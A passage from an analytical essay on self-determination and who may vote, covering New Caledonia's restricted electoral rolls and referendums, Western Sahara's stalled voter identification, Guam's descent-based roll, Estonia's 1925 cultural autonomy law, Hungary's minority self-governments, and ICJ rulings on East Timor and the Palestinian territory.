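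The second complainant, Bruno Py, was a law lecturer whom France had posted to a university in Nouméa, the capital, in 1995. In 1999, officials refused to put him on the provincial electoral roll because he had not lived in New Caledonia for ten years. He later returned to mainland France. His case was harder to dismiss than Gillot's because it concerned elections to a legislature.

In *Py v. France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that long-term residents of New Caledonia had more at stake than Py, a temporary lecturer. But Py had been subject to the laws of its Congress, including criminal laws that could carry up to ten years in prison, and the ten years' residence required to vote amounted to two full terms of the Congress. A wait of only four years had been approved in an earlier case about an Italian region. The court wrote that the ten-year requirement "might appear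 disproportionate".

The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for France because the European Convention on Human Rights allows for "local requirements" in overseas territories. The court found that the test had helped to calm a bloody conflict, and that New Caledonia was in a transitional phase with an "incomplete and provisional" system.

Both rulings thus depended on the restrictions being part of a process that would end. They also came before the freeze of 2007. A lecturer who arrived in 1999 and stayed would have joined the roll considered in *Py* after ten years, but under the freeze he could never join. Neither body's reasoning seems to justify this permanent exclusion once the process is over, and the two sides in New Caledonia disagree about whether it is.

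### Three referendums

The Nouméa Accord allowed up to three votes on independence, and New Caledonia held all of them.

| Date | Against independence | For independence | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2018 | 56.7% | 43.3% | 81.0% |
| 4 October 2020 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 85.7% |
| 12 December 2021 | 96.5% | 3.5% | 43.9% |

In the 2020 referendum, the two sides were fewer than 10,000 votes apart, while about 34,000 people on the general roll could not vote. If they had been allowed to vote, turned out at the same rate as everyone else and all opposed independence, the No vote would have risen to about 61 per cent. A roll limited to Kanaks would almost certainly have produced a large majority for independence. In the Loyalty Islands, where nearly everyone is Kanak, about 84 per cent voted for it. The same population could therefore have narrowly rejected independence, easily rejected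 it or chosen it, depending on who was on the roll.

The third referendum failed for a different reason. Covid-19 began spreading in New Caledonia in September 2021 and killed more than 200 people within a few months, many of them Kanak. Independence leaders asked France to postpone the vote because Kanak communities were in mourning and could not campaign. When France refused, the leaders called a boycott. The French government then treated the result as the third and last No under the accord.

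In its *Concluding observations on the sixth periodic report of France* (2024), the UN Human Rights Committee noted that 56.13 per cent of voters abstained and that the vote clashed with the mourning period. It concluded that the way France organised the vote denied the Kanak people the opportunity to give their free, prior and informed consent.

The independence side had gained more than three points between the first two votes and had good reason to want a proper third one. This weakens the objection that any side expecting to lose could invalidate a referendum by boycotting it. The Committee's wording is harder to defend. In *Gillot* it had declined to define the people and accepted a joint electorate of everyone with strong ties to the territory. In 2024 it wrote of the consent of the Kanak people in particular, without explaining what should happen if Kanaks voted for independence and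 the joint electorate rejected it.

### Opening the provincial roll

In 2024 President Emmanuel Macron's government proposed a constitutional amendment to let everyone born in New Caledonia, and anyone with ten years' uninterrupted residence, vote in provincial elections. Supporters saw this as restoring ordinary democracy after three votes against independence, but many Kanaks saw it as a return to Messmer's policy. Riots broke out in May as the National Assembly approved the amendment, and fourteen people died. Decloitre's *French National Assembly allows ‘native’ voters to take part* puts the damage at more than €2 billion and the fall in local economic output at 13.5 per cent. The government later abandoned the amendment.

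Negotiators tried a broader settlement in July 2025 at Bougival, near Paris. Their accord proposed a New Caledonian state within the French constitutional order, with its own nationality. Newcomers could acquire this nationality, and with it the provincial vote, after ten years' residence if they met integration conditions. The journalist Nic Maclellan reports that the FLNKS opposed the accord partly because it overturned the restricted rolls. The French Senate passed a bill to implement the accord in February 2026, but the National Assembly rejected it on 2 April without debating its substance.

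Elections to the Congress were by then almost two years late, and the Constitutional Council had ruled out any delay beyond 28 June 2026. The government turned to a much smaller reform that Georges Naturel, a senator from New Caledonia, had proposed a year earlier. It would automatically add people born in New Caledonia to the provincial roll. The Senate passed it on 18 May by 304 votes to 20, and the National Assembly two days later by 386 to 127.

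In April 2026 the general roll had about 218,700 voters, of whom 37,492, or 17.1 per cent, could not vote in provincial elections. The new law added 10,569 of them to the provincial roll, leaving 26,923, or 12.3 per cent, excluded. The final provincial roll had 192,584 voters, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes (2026), slightly more than the law alone accounts for.

Of those 10,569 people, 4,145 had customary civil status. A freeze meant to protect Kanaks from being outvoted had therefore shut out thousands of them. They made up 39 per cent of the new voters, close to the Kanak share of the population, so the reform did not obviously favour either side.

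The largest FLNKS party still opposed the law. Its leader, the deputy Emmanuel Tjibaou, said that the roll should change only as part of a comprehensive agreement on decolonisation. This position is hard on a 20-year-old Kanak who wants to vote. It makes more sense as a defence of the 1998 bargain, because if the parliament in Paris can add voters whom nobody objects to, it could later add more contentious ones. A more moderate independence group, the UNI, supported the law.

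The French government also wanted to give the vote to people who had been married to, or in a civil partnership with, a provincial voter for at least five years. This would have added roughly 1,500 to 1,800 people, but the National Assembly rejected the amendment by 164 votes to 163. According to Maclellan, some deputies from the governing bloc and the Socialist Party voted against it because they feared it would make the whole law unconstitutional. Philippe Gomès, a local party leader who personally favoured including spouses, had warned the Senate that doing so could provoke "a new insurrection".

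The Constitutional Council approved the law on 28 May, reasoning that birth in New Caledonia indicated lasting establishment there, that restrictions remained in place, and that the change reduced an exception to universal suffrage (Decloitre, 2026, *French Constitutional Council approves changes to New Caledonia’s electoral roll*). France's highest administrative court had similarly advised in 2023 that the restrictions would eventually exceed what the accord needed.

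New Caledonia's provincial elections of 28 June left the balance of power almost the same as before, according to the local magazine DNC's *Provinciales 2026* (2026). *Official results confirmed for New Caledonia's provincial elections* (Decloitre, 2026) reports that the main alliance against independence won 24 of the 54 seats in the Congress and three pro-independence groups won 26 between them. The remaining four went to Éveil océanien, a centrist party that mainly represents people from the islands of Wallis and Futuna. Turnout was 63.7 per cent, according to AFP's *Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026).

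The allocation of seats also affected the result. AFP's *Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026) notes that the South, which mostly opposes independence, has fewer seats than its population warrants. On the final roll, each Congress seat represented about 3,980 voters in the South and about 2,870 in the North. Opening the roll further would therefore add voters mainly in the South, where each vote carries the least weight.

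### Western Sahara

New Caledonians at least agreed on an electoral roll for long enough to use it. Western Sahara was a Spanish colony whose people were largely nomadic. Morocco and Mauritania both claimed it. In 1974 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the territory had belonged to nobody when Spain colonised it in the 1880s and, if not, what legal ties it had with its neighbours.

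The Court replied on 16 October 1975 that the territory had not been ownerless, because organised peoples lived there under chiefs who had made agreements with Spain. It found that some tribes had owed allegiance to the Sultan of Morocco, and that some groups had shared rights in land with what is now Mauritania. But neither tie amounted to sovereignty over the territory or affected the right of its people to decide its future by freely expressing their will. Judge Hardy Dillard wrote in a separate opinion that "it is for the people to determine the destiny of the territory."

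King Hassan II of Morocco focused on the finding about allegiance and announced that same day that his subjects would march into the territory. About 350,000 Moroccans did so in November. Spain handed the administration to Morocco and Mauritania and left. The Polisario Front, the Sahrawi independence movement, fought both countries, and tens of thousands of Sahrawis fled to camps in Algeria. Mauritania withdrew in 1979. In 1991 Morocco and Polisario stopped fighting on the understanding that the UN would hold a referendum in January 1992 on whether the territory would become independent or join Morocco.

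The plan began with a 1974 Spanish census that had counted about 74,000 Sahrawis. Polisario wanted the voter roll to follow it closely. Morocco wanted to add many more members of Sahrawi tribes, a large number of whom lived in southern Morocco. A wider roll would help Morocco, but the census was imperfect because nomads had been away during the count, colonial borders cut through grazing lands, and some families had fled north from French and Spanish forces in 1958.

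In December 1991 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, proposed five ways to qualify:

- The person was on the revised 1974 census list.
- The person had been living in the territory in 1974 as a member of a Sahrawi tribe, but the census had missed them.
- The person was a parent or child of someone in either of those groups.
- The person had a Sahrawi father who had been born in the territory.
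- The person belonged to a Sahrawi tribe of the territory and had lived there before December 1974 for six consecutive years, or for twelve years with interruptions.

The UN began interviewing applicants in August 1994. Applicants had to appear in person before UN officials, with observers from both sides present. Few had birth certificates, so the officials relied heavily on tribal elders, known as sheikhs, to confirm each applicant's father and where the family had lived. Usually one sheikh came from each side, and the two often disagreed. Work stopped in 1996 over three tribal groups that Morocco wanted to include and Polisario regarded as largely Moroccan. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, negotiated a restart in 1997.

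By the end of 1999 the UN had interviewed about 198,500 people and accepted about 86,400, or 44 per cent. It had accepted just over 2,100 of some 51,000 applicants from the three disputed groups. The roll looked much more like the one Polisario wanted, and more than 130,000 appeals followed, nearly all from the Moroccan side. Many appellants wanted to bring new witnesses, so hearing every appeal could have meant repeating most of the identification process. Secretary-General Kofi Annan reported in February 2000 that a vote before 2002 was unlikely, and that the UN had no means to enforce the result if one side rejected it. The Security Council asked Baker to look for another solution.

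The response to Baker's 2003 plan suggests that the voter roll was no longer the main obstacle. Under the plan, a referendum would follow a few years of self-government. Voters would include refugees, people the UN had already accepted as voters, and everyone who had lived in the territory since the end of 1999, including Moroccan settlers. This roll was far better for Morocco than the earlier one. Polisario accepted the plan, but Morocco rejected it because independence would still be on the ballot. The UN has never held the vote, and the Security Council has since moved towards supporting autonomy under Morocco.

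In Western Sahara, UN officials finished a provisional voter list despite poor records and hostile witnesses. The process failed because the ballot had only two options, so each side could predict the result from the list, and the side that expected to lose had no reason to let the vote go ahead. In New Caledonia, the Nouméa Accord gave both sides real powers while they waited and the prospect of more than one vote, which made a disappointing electoral roll easier to accept.

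### Guam's descent-based roll

Guam, a Pacific island that the United States took from Spain in 1898, tried a narrower electorate. Its Indigenous people, the Chamorros, are now a minority, largely because of migration under American rule. In 2000 Guam's legislature called for a vote on whether the island should seek independence, free association with the United States or statehood. Only "Native Inhabitants of Guam" could vote, defined by the law as people who had become US citizens through a 1950 Act of Congress, and their descendants.

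Arnold Davis, a white resident of Guam, tried to register and was refused. In *Davis v. Guam* (2019), a US federal appeals court held that the rule violated the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids denying the vote because of race. The definition did not mention Chamorros, but nearly everyone who gained citizenship under the 1950 Act was Chamorro, and Guam had earlier used almost the same wording to define "Chamorro". The judges followed a 2000 Supreme Court decision that struck down a Hawaiian election in which only descendants of the islands' early inhabitants could vote, and concluded that ancestry served as a proxy for race.

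Guam argued that the vote was not binding and would only tell Washington what a colonised people wanted. The judges replied that the vote would still commit Guam's government to a position on a public issue. In 2020 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The judgment is sound as a reading of the Fifteenth Amendment, which has no exception for decolonisation, but less convincing as an account of who was colonised. Guam's category of eligible voters came from Congress's decision in 1950 to grant citizenship to a population that the US Navy had governed for half a century. One can describe that population by its race, but also by what the United States did to it. The New Caledonian roll would probably have survived longer in an international forum than in an American court, because the UN committee could interpret the right to vote in light of self-determination. Guam's roll, however,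 gave people no way to qualify through residence, and France had conceded in *Gillot* that a roll for one community alone would be unlawful.

### Residence, birth, descent and affected interest

Residence is the usual test for voting because residents have to live under the result. It fails badly where the governing power controls who lives in the territory. Messmer could plan to change the outcome of a future vote in New Caledonia by encouraging migration, and Morocco could do the same in Western Sahara. A governing power can also remove its opponents. A residence test applied to the Chagos Islands after 1973 would have given the vote to the staff of a military base and excluded every islander Britain had deported. A long waiting period makes it harder to change the electorate through migration but does not prevent it, since settlers who stay long enough will qualify.

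Birth in the territory is easier to prove and harder to arrange at short notice, but it is weak evidence of a person's present ties. In Upper Silesia, people who had left for Berlin years earlier came back to vote. A birth test also allows a government to outnumber a colonised people by waiting about 18 years for settlers' children to reach voting age. Yet it is hard to defend excluding those children for what a government did before they were born. The people who joined New Caledonia's provincial roll in 2026 were blameless, and many had never lived anywhere else.

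A descent test protects a colonised people from both kinds of manipulation, because later migration cannot change who someone's grandparents were. It can also include exiles, as the Western Saharan criteria did. The drawback is that the right to vote becomes hereditary. A family could live in Guam for a century and still be unable to vote, while a descendant who had just moved there from California could register. The test also has no end date, so a remedy for colonisation that was meant to be temporary can divide citizens by ancestry indefinitely.

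Residence, birth and descent all stand in for affected interest, the idea that people should vote on a decision if it affects them. France relied on this idea when it spoke of the population "concerned", as did Py when he pointed out that the Congress could pass laws that would send him to prison. The principle is more attractive than the other three, but it does not produce a list of voters. The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), argued that who is affected depends on which options are considered and which one wins, so a roll of everyone with a possible stake would cover almost the whole world. New Caledonian independence would affect French taxpayers and foreign buyers of nickel, and few people think they should vote on it. If only the people most affected may vote, somebody has to measure the effect, and officials will probably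 fall back on the same three criteria.

New Caledonia's referendum roll met these objections fairly well by accepting several kinds of ties. Its cut-off dates mattered at least as much, because they stopped either side from improving its chances by bringing people in. Someone who moved to New Caledonia in 2017, for example, could not vote in 2018. But the same dates exclude more and more ordinary residents as the years pass. The Nouméa Accord was supposed to solve this by ending with a decision, but the boycott of 2021 left the restrictions in place without a decision that both sides accept.

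## Estonia's law of 1925 and self-government without territory

A referendum on a territory's future does little for a people outnumbered everywhere they live. In 1922 Germans made up 1.7 per cent of Estonia's population and were not a majority in any municipality, so no border could have given them a government of their own.

Two Austrian socialists, Karl Renner and Otto Bauer, had worked on this problem in the last decades of the Habsburg Empire, where Germans, Czechs, Poles and Jews often lived in the same towns. Renner proposed an answer in *State and Nation* (1899), and Bauer developed it in *The Question of Nationalities and Social Democracy* (1907). Catholics and Protestants could live on the same street and belong to separate churches with their own officials and funds, and Renner and Bauer thought nations could be organized the same way. Each adult would declare a nationality, and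 everyone who declared the same one would form an association covering the whole state, with public powers over schools and culture and the right to tax its members. Lawyers now call this non-territorial autonomy.

Renner still wanted regional governments to handle matters that people share because they live in the same place, such as roads and the economy. He thought Austria's nations fought so bitterly over provinces because whichever nation controlled a province controlled its schools. Bauer added that workers kept moving to industrial towns, and that under territorial rule a Czech who moved to a German town lost any say over his children's schooling.

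Austria tried part of the idea in Moravia from 1905, where Czechs and Germans voted on separate rolls for fixed shares of the seats in the provincial assembly. The empire collapsed before anyone set up the associations. According to David Smith's *Estonia* (2016), Estonian, Baltic German and Jewish politicians had encountered the idea in Russian revolutionary politics, and they brought it into the new Estonian republic.

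### How a minority set up a council

None of the minority treaties of 1919 bound Estonia. Its parliament passed the cultural autonomy law in February 1925 to keep a promise in the country's constitution. *Gesetze und Verordnungen betreffend die deutsche Kulturselbstverwaltung* (1926), a German edition of the law, includes the reasons given by the parliamentary committee that prepared the law. The committee believed that Estonia was the first state to attempt cultural autonomy and had no model to copy.

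The law named the Germans, Russians and Swedes, and also covered any other minority of at least 3,000 people. The committee's draft had set the threshold at 4,000, which would have left little margin for Estonia's roughly 4,400 Jews. A minority had to pass through four stages:

1. Its representatives applied to the government, and local authorities then listed all the voters they believed belonged to it.
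2. Anyone on the list had two months to remove their name. Those who remained formed the national register, which had to include at least half of the adults of that nationality in the latest census.
3. The registered voters elected a cultural council of 20 to 60 members for three years. At least half of them had to vote.
4. Two-thirds of the council's full membership had to vote in favour of self-government.

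If a minority fell short on registration, turnout or the final vote, it had to wait three years before applying again.

The committee recognised that listing people unless they objected was in tension with the principle that individuals choose their own nationality. But it feared that if people had to opt in, activists would turn registration into a political campaign and one faction could end up running the institutions. After the first election, new members had to ask to join. Members could leave with six months' notice, although they owed taxes until the end of the budget year and the minority's institutions could refuse to take them back. Children took their parents' nationality. If the parents had different nationalities and could not agree, the children took the father's.

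The committee separated nationality from both citizenship and descent. It held that a person's nationality depended on freely declaring that they belonged to a cultural community, and that a minority legally consisted of the citizens on its register. This goes further towards solving Jennings's problem than anything in the disputes over territory. Nobody had to define who was German, and a person who disliked the result could leave the register without moving house. The people in Moutier who voted for Bern had no comparable option.

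The state still decided which groups could have a register. In *Depriving Small Ethnic Minorities of Legal Existence?*, Tark (2026) examined court cases from the 1920s about people who wanted their identity documents to record them as German. Estonia's Supreme Court let them choose, but held that this freedom covered only nationalities that met the conditions of the 1925 law. Smaller groups therefore did not exist as minorities in law. Tark found that the rulings had little effect on what individuals could choose in practice.

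A council and its executive ran the minority's schools and other cultural institutions, made rules that bound the minority's members, and could tax them with the government's approval. The state and local authorities kept paying their share of the cost of public schools, and members still owed all their ordinary taxes. The government supervised the councils much as it supervised county authorities, and it could dissolve a council and call new elections. The law also allowed the government to set up the same arrangement for Estonians in districts where a minority was the local majority.

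### Who used the law

The Germans applied first. They needed to register about 6,000 adults and registered 11,562, almost as many as the census had counted. In October 1925, 67 per cent of them voted, and the 38 members they elected chose self-government unanimously. The Jewish community elected a council of 25 in May 1926, with a turnout of 71 per cent.

Before the law, most pupils in German-language education had attended underfunded private schools that charged high fees. The German council brought public and private schools into one network and made elementary education free, paying for this partly with a tax on employed members that rose with income. Local authorities wanted to base their contributions on the share of the population on the German register, but the council wanted them based on the number of pupils and classes, and it eventually won. In 1928 the council claimed that registered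 parents saved money overall, even after paying the tax. This was the council's own figure, but so many Germans would probably not have stayed on the register if the tax had been a bad bargain.

The Jewish council had a harder time because its members disagreed about what Jewish culture was. Its Zionist majority made Hebrew a language of instruction at the secondary school in Tallinn. Some parents who wanted Yiddish founded a private school, which the council refused to include in its network. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that the Yiddishists on the council resigned in protest. When the council gained the sole right to decide whether members' children could transfer to schools outside its network, some parents left the register. Even so, the share of Jewish pupils who attended the council's schools rose from 33 per cent in the mid-1920s to 56 per cent by 1935, according to Smith.

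The Russians, Estonia's largest minority with 8.2 per cent of the population, never set up a council, and neither did the Swedes. Kuldkepp, in *The Estonian Swedish National Minority and the Estonian Cultural Autonomy Law*, shows that the Swedes were interested in cultural autonomy. Their leader Hans Pöhl had campaigned for it before Estonia declared independence, and he helped draft the first version of the law. But most of the roughly 8,000 Swedes were poor farmers and fishermen, and their newspaper concluded in 1924 that a national council would cost more than they could afford. They also lived close enough together on the coast and islands to run some municipalities in Swedish, which gave them control over primary schools. Many Russians near the eastern border were in a similar position, and Russian leaders were divided.

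The law therefore worked best for minorities that were scattered, organised and fairly well off. A poor minority gains little from the right to tax itself, and the Swedes and Russians preferred local governments funded by general taxes.

### How the councils ended

Within a few years, the state began to restrict people's choice of nationality. A law of the late 1920s barred people of Estonian descent from registering as German. In December 1933, after a Nazi sympathiser had briefly taken over the main Baltic German party, the government dissolved the German council but let its executive continue (Laurits, *Cultural Self-Governments of the Jewish and German National Minorities*). In March 1934, Konstantin Päts, who had supported the law of 1925 as prime minister, suspended parliamentary democracy. A law passed that year required children with at least one Estonian parent to attend Estonian-language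 schools.

Historians disagree about how much autonomy survived under Päts. Smith thinks Päts greatly reduced it, while Brueggemann finds the system largely intact. Weiss-Wendt, in *Thanks to the Germans!*, argues that the regime kept the system mainly to avoid a conflict with Nazi Germany. If so, the Jewish council survived partly because the regime feared Hitler. Most Germans left for the Reich at the end of 1939, after Hitler and Stalin had divided the region, and the Soviet authorities abolished the Jewish institutions in 1940.

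### Hungary's minority self-governments

Hungary revived the idea on a much larger scale in 1993. It recognised 13 minorities, including the Roma, the Germans and the Slovaks, and let them elect local and national self-governments. There have been about 2,000 local ones since 2006. They can run schools and cultural institutions, and a municipality must get their consent for certain decisions about minority education and culture.

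The first version had no register because minority leaders did not want one. After the Second World War, Hungary had used answers in the 1941 census to decide which Germans to expel. Without a register, any voter could vote for a minority's candidates and anyone could stand. Far more people voted than belonged to the minorities, and some candidates stood for one minority and then for another at the next election. Hungarians called this "ethnobusiness", since a seat brought some public money and influence.

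The best-known case came from Jászladány, a small town where the Roma self-government had opposed a private school that would have separated most non-Roma children from Roma pupils. In 2002 non-Roma candidates, including the mayor's wife, took control of the Roma self-government, which then consented to the school.

In 2005, Parliament required voters to declare that they belonged to a minority and to join a temporary register. Candidates needed a nomination from a minority organisation and had to declare that they knew the minority's language and culture. About 200,000 people registered in 2006, more than half of them Roma. A law of 2011 later limited local elections to places where the census had counted enough members of the minority. These reforms reduced the abuse but could not end it, because officials had no right to check whether a declaration was true. The Permanent Court had accepted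 the same weakness in Upper Silesia to avoid official inquiries into ethnicity, but in Jászladány the lack of such inquiries harmed Roma children.

Studies of the Roma bodies found mixed results. Martin Kovats (2001) argued that the first national Roma self-government gave ministers a convenient partner to consult but had little money and little influence over the unemployment and bad housing that mattered most to Roma. Kai Schafft and David Brown (2000) found that some local Roma bodies nevertheless organised useful development projects where they had good contacts inside and outside the community. For years the state paid each local body the same basic grant, whatever the size or poverty of its community. The German minority did better, with established organisations and support from Germany, and its national body now runs schools.

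Turnout elsewhere varies widely. In Serbia, about 54 per cent of registered voters took part in the first direct elections to minority councils in 2010, but turnout for Croatia's largely advisory minority councils has often been below 15 per cent. The figures are hard to compare because Croatia puts people on the minority roll automatically, whereas Serbian voters had to sign up. Still, people have little reason to vote for a body that can only give advice.

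Estonia's system is weaker today than it was in 1925. Mikko Lagerspetz titled his 2014 study of the current Act "The Erosion of a Promise". The Act, published in Riigi Teataja, the official gazette, keeps the threshold of about 3,000 and adds Jews to the groups it names. The Ingrian Finns elected a council under it in 2004 and the Swedes in 2007, but neither council can tax its members.

### The Roma claim

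Europe has perhaps 10 to 12 million Roma, who are a minority almost everywhere, with exceptions such as the municipality of Šuto Orizari in Skopje. In July 2000 a World Romani Congress in Prague declared that the Roma were a nation that did not want a state, and asked for representation as a nation in international bodies. This claim does not fit the law on external self-determination, whose options all settle the status of a territory.

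Nobody has elected a body that can speak for all Roma. The delegates in Prague came from Roma organisations. Some groups that outsiders call Roma, such as many German Sinti, prefer a separate identity. Renner's register could supply an electorate, but Roma have good reasons to refuse to join such a register. German police kept files on "Gypsies" from 1899, and the Nazis later used such records in the genocide. In 2013 a newspaper revealed that police in southern Sweden held a database of more than 4,000 Roma, including small children.

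Kovats objected that talk of a Roma nation lets governments treat Roma poverty as somebody else's responsibility. This is a real danger, and some politicians would welcome the excuse. But the congress did not ask Roma to give up their citizenship, and Estonia's Germans kept all the rights and duties of citizens while running their own schools.

### What a register cannot do

The gravest objection to non-territorial autonomy is that registers of a minority's members can be used to persecute them. During the German occupation of the Netherlands, officials adapted a very thorough population register to track Jews. Responsible Data's *Dangerous Data* reports that 73 per cent of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. Records were only one reason for the difference. In Estonia, German forces and their Estonian collaborators killed about 1,000 Jews, nearly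 all who had remained. *"Jewish" Files* (Weiss-Wendt 2009) describes militiamen in Narva going from house to house with a list of 179 names. One woman survived in hiding after a friend of her husband erased her ethnicity from official records.

Nothing in these accounts shows that the killers used the Jewish council's register, and Estonia also recorded nationality in identity documents and the census. Defenders of non-territorial autonomy can therefore argue that the register added little to the danger the state had already created. They can also propose that minorities hold their own lists, or that officials destroy the lists after each election. But a council needs a permanent list to tax its members, so the safest registers can support only weak institutions.

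Critics also complain that governments grant these bodies power over culture and little else. Estonia had removed church affairs and social welfare from the draft law, and in 1927 the German community lost Tallinn's cathedral to the Estonian branch of the Lutheran Church despite widespread opposition from Germans. Smith gives the Estonian system nine points out of 15 on a scale of autonomy, and notes that the country had no forum where its nationalities could discuss wider disputes. Defenders reply that control of schools largely decides whether a language survives, and that governments will grant this control because it doesn't threaten their borders. This is a good argument in the case of a scattered minority, since the realistic alternative is usually no self-government.

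Self-government without territory is much less convincing for peoples who depend on a particular place. Two neighbours can send their children to different schools, but they cannot easily live under different police forces or have different rules for the same river. Renner replied that territorial governments should handle such matters and that nations should share power in them. That leaves a small people outvoted on matters that cannot be divided. Finland's Sámi Parliament, for example, cannot stop a mine. A council elected from a register could have run schools for the Endorois, but it could not have returned their pastures at Lake Bogoria.

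## East Timor, the Palestinian territory and what outside powers owe a people

The Endorois lost their pastures to their own government, while the East Timorese, the Palestinians and the Sahrawis of Western Sahara lost control of their land to foreign armies. Other states then had to decide whether to sign treaties with the new rulers, buy fish and tomatoes from the territories, or refuse to deal with those rulers over the territories. The law governing these decisions rests on the idea that some duties are owed to everyone.

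### From Barcelona Traction to East Timor

A state can normally sue another state only for breaching a duty owed to itself. In 1966 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) used this rule to dismiss a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought over apartheid in South West Africa, now Namibia. The judges split evenly, and the casting vote of the court's president decided the case.

Four years later the Court took a broader view in Belgium's suit against Spain over the bankruptcy of Barcelona Traction, a Canadian electricity company operating in Catalonia. Belgium told the ICJ (1970) that Belgians held 88 per cent of the company's shares, but the judges rejected the claim because the right to sue for harm to the company belonged to Canada. They also distinguished duties between particular states from duties "towards the international community as a whole", in which every state has a legal interest.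 Memeti identifies this passage as the first appearance of the *erga omnes* concept. The judges' examples of such duties were the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination. They did not mention self-determination, and the passage did not affect the outcome of the case.

Portugal left its colony of East Timor in 1975. Indonesia invaded that December and annexed the territory the following July, claiming that the people had asked it to. The UN Security Council twice called on Indonesia to withdraw. Australia's foreign minister said in January 1978 that his government still opposed the invasion, but that Indonesian control was "a reality with which we must come to terms". Australia also wanted access to the seabed between its coast and East Timor's, and in 1989 it signed a treaty with Indonesia to exploit the area jointly. Portugal, which the UN had named as the administering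 power, sued Australia at the International Court of Justice in 1991. It could not sue Indonesia, which had not accepted the court's jurisdiction.

In *East Timor (Portugal v. Australia)* (1995), the ICJ called Portugal's assertion that self-determination has an *erga omnes* character "irreproachable", but held by 14 votes to 2 that it could not decide the case. Whether Australia had acted wrongfully by signing a treaty with Indonesia depended on whether Indonesia could make treaties for East Timor, which in turn depended on whether its invasion and presence there were lawful. The court could not rule on that without Indonesia's consent, even though the duty to respect self-determination is owed to everyone.

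The judges contrasted this with a case that Nauru had brought against Australia alone, although Australia had administered the island with Britain and New Zealand. A ruling against Australia might have affected the other two, but the Court did not have to judge them first. Christopher Weeramantry, one of the two dissenters, thought the Court could also judge Australia separately over East Timor. According to the UN's *Case Concerning East Timor*, he objected that Australia had made a deal over a people's non-renewable resources, for an initial forty years, without consulting them or their representative. His objection is persuasive because Australia itself failed to consult them, whatever Indonesia had done.

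The judges' treatment of the UN resolutions was less convincing, because it implies that states can weaken a duty by ignoring it. Portugal argued that the UN had already settled East Timor's status, so the Court could rely on that without ruling on Indonesia's conduct. The judges replied that the resolutions did not oblige states to deal only with Portugal. They noted that several states had signed treaties with Indonesia that could apply to East Timor, and that the UN had taken no action on Portugal's protest about the 1989 treaty.

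The East Timorese could not appear before the Court, and Judge Shigeru Oda pointed out that it had no evidence of their views on a case brought on their behalf. Green Left's *World Court ruling* (1995) reports that José Ramos-Horta, who represented the resistance abroad, still treated the judgment as an endorsement of his people's right to self-determination.

### Four separate duties

Outsiders owe a people several different things:

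- They must not use force to deprive it of self-determination.
- They must not recognise as lawful a situation that a serious breach has created.
- They must not give aid or assistance that helps to maintain that situation.
- They must cooperate to end it by lawful means.

The ban on force appears in resolution 2625. The other three duties appear in articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under the articles, these duties apply when a state seriously breaches a peremptory norm, which is a rule that no treaty can override.

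A government can keep some of these duties and break others. Australia did not help to invade East Timor, but it recognised the annexation, and its treaty arguably helped Indonesia to consolidate control. A state can satisfy the duties about force, recognition and aid just by staying out of a dispute entirely. The duty to cooperate requires it to do something, but the articles do not specify how much, so governments can easily claim to have done enough.

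Refusing recognition can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. When the Court advised states in 1971 not to deal with South Africa as the ruler of Namibia, it made an exception for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring them would have made Namibians suffer for South Africa's wrong.

### The Palestinian people before the Court

In its 2004 opinion on the barrier that Israel was building in the West Bank, the Court said that the existence of a "Palestinian people" was no longer in issue. It noted that Israel had recognised the Palestine Liberation Organization as that people's representative in 1993, and that a 1995 agreement referred to the people's legitimate rights. Because the Court relied on the occupying state's own words, it did not have to apply a test of language or history. This approach would not have helped the Endorois, since Kenya had never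 made such an admission. It also did not settle who belonged to the people, including how refugees living abroad would take part in a decision.

The judges found that the barrier's route, together with Israeli settlements, severely impeded Palestinian self-determination. By 13 votes to 2, they told other states not to recognise the resulting situation or help maintain it. Pieter Kooijmans, who voted against this part, asked what a government was supposed to do to avoid recognising a wall. His objection was fair, because the opinion gave governments almost no practical guidance.

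The opinion of July 2024 was much more specific. The General Assembly had asked about the whole occupation since 1967, and the judges described four elements of self-determination:

- The right covers the people's territory as a whole. Law for Palestine's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice* notes that the judges treated the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Gaza as a single unit.
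- The people is protected from acts that disperse its population or undermine its integrity as a people.
- It has permanent sovereignty over its natural resources.
- It may freely determine its political status and pursue its own development.

A people can arguably lose much of its right to self-determination before anyone holds a vote. The ICJ's *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024) shows how planning rules can disperse people without formally expelling them. Area C makes up more than 60 per cent of the West Bank, but less than 1 per cent of its land is available for Palestinian construction. Many Palestinians therefore build without permits and risk demolition.

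Becker reports in *Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices of Israel* that the judges held by 11 to 4 that Israel's presence was unlawful and had to end as rapidly as possible. They held by 14 to 1 that Israel had to stop new settlement, evacuate the settlers and make reparation.

Three of the four judges who dissented on Israel's presence, Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham and Bogdan Aurescu, agreed that the settlement policy was unlawful but denied that this made the entire occupation unlawful. They thought the majority had given too little weight to Israel's security and to the agreements of the 1990s. The fourth, Julia Sebutinde, thought the Court should have declined to answer because it lacked balanced information and the parties had to negotiate. The three judges' objection is serious because evidence about settlements does not show that Israel could safely withdraw its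 army from every area. The majority answered that security concerns cannot justify annexation, and that an occupier cannot attach conditions to a people's right to self-determination.

*Separate opinion of Judge Cleveland* agrees with the majority but adds that the people of Israel also have a right to self-determination. It says that violent attacks on Israel, and other states' refusal to accept its existence, violate that right.

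The judges held by 12 votes to 3 that other states must not recognise the unlawful situation or help to maintain it. States must distinguish between Israel and the occupied territory in their dealings, avoid treaties in which Israel claims to act for the territory, and take steps to prevent trade and investment that help to maintain the situation. The judges left it to the General Assembly and the Security Council to work out how to end Israel's presence.

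In September 2024 the Assembly demanded, by 124 votes to 14 with 43 abstentions, that Israel leave the Palestinian territory within twelve months. Israel did not leave, and in August 2025 it approved a large settlement project east of Jerusalem that would nearly cut the West Bank in two. Slovenia and Spain banned imports from the settlements that summer and autumn. Britain, France, Canada and Australia recognised a Palestinian state in September 2025. The Court had not required recognition, which was easier for them than restricting trade with Israel would have been.

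### Consent to trade in Western Sahara

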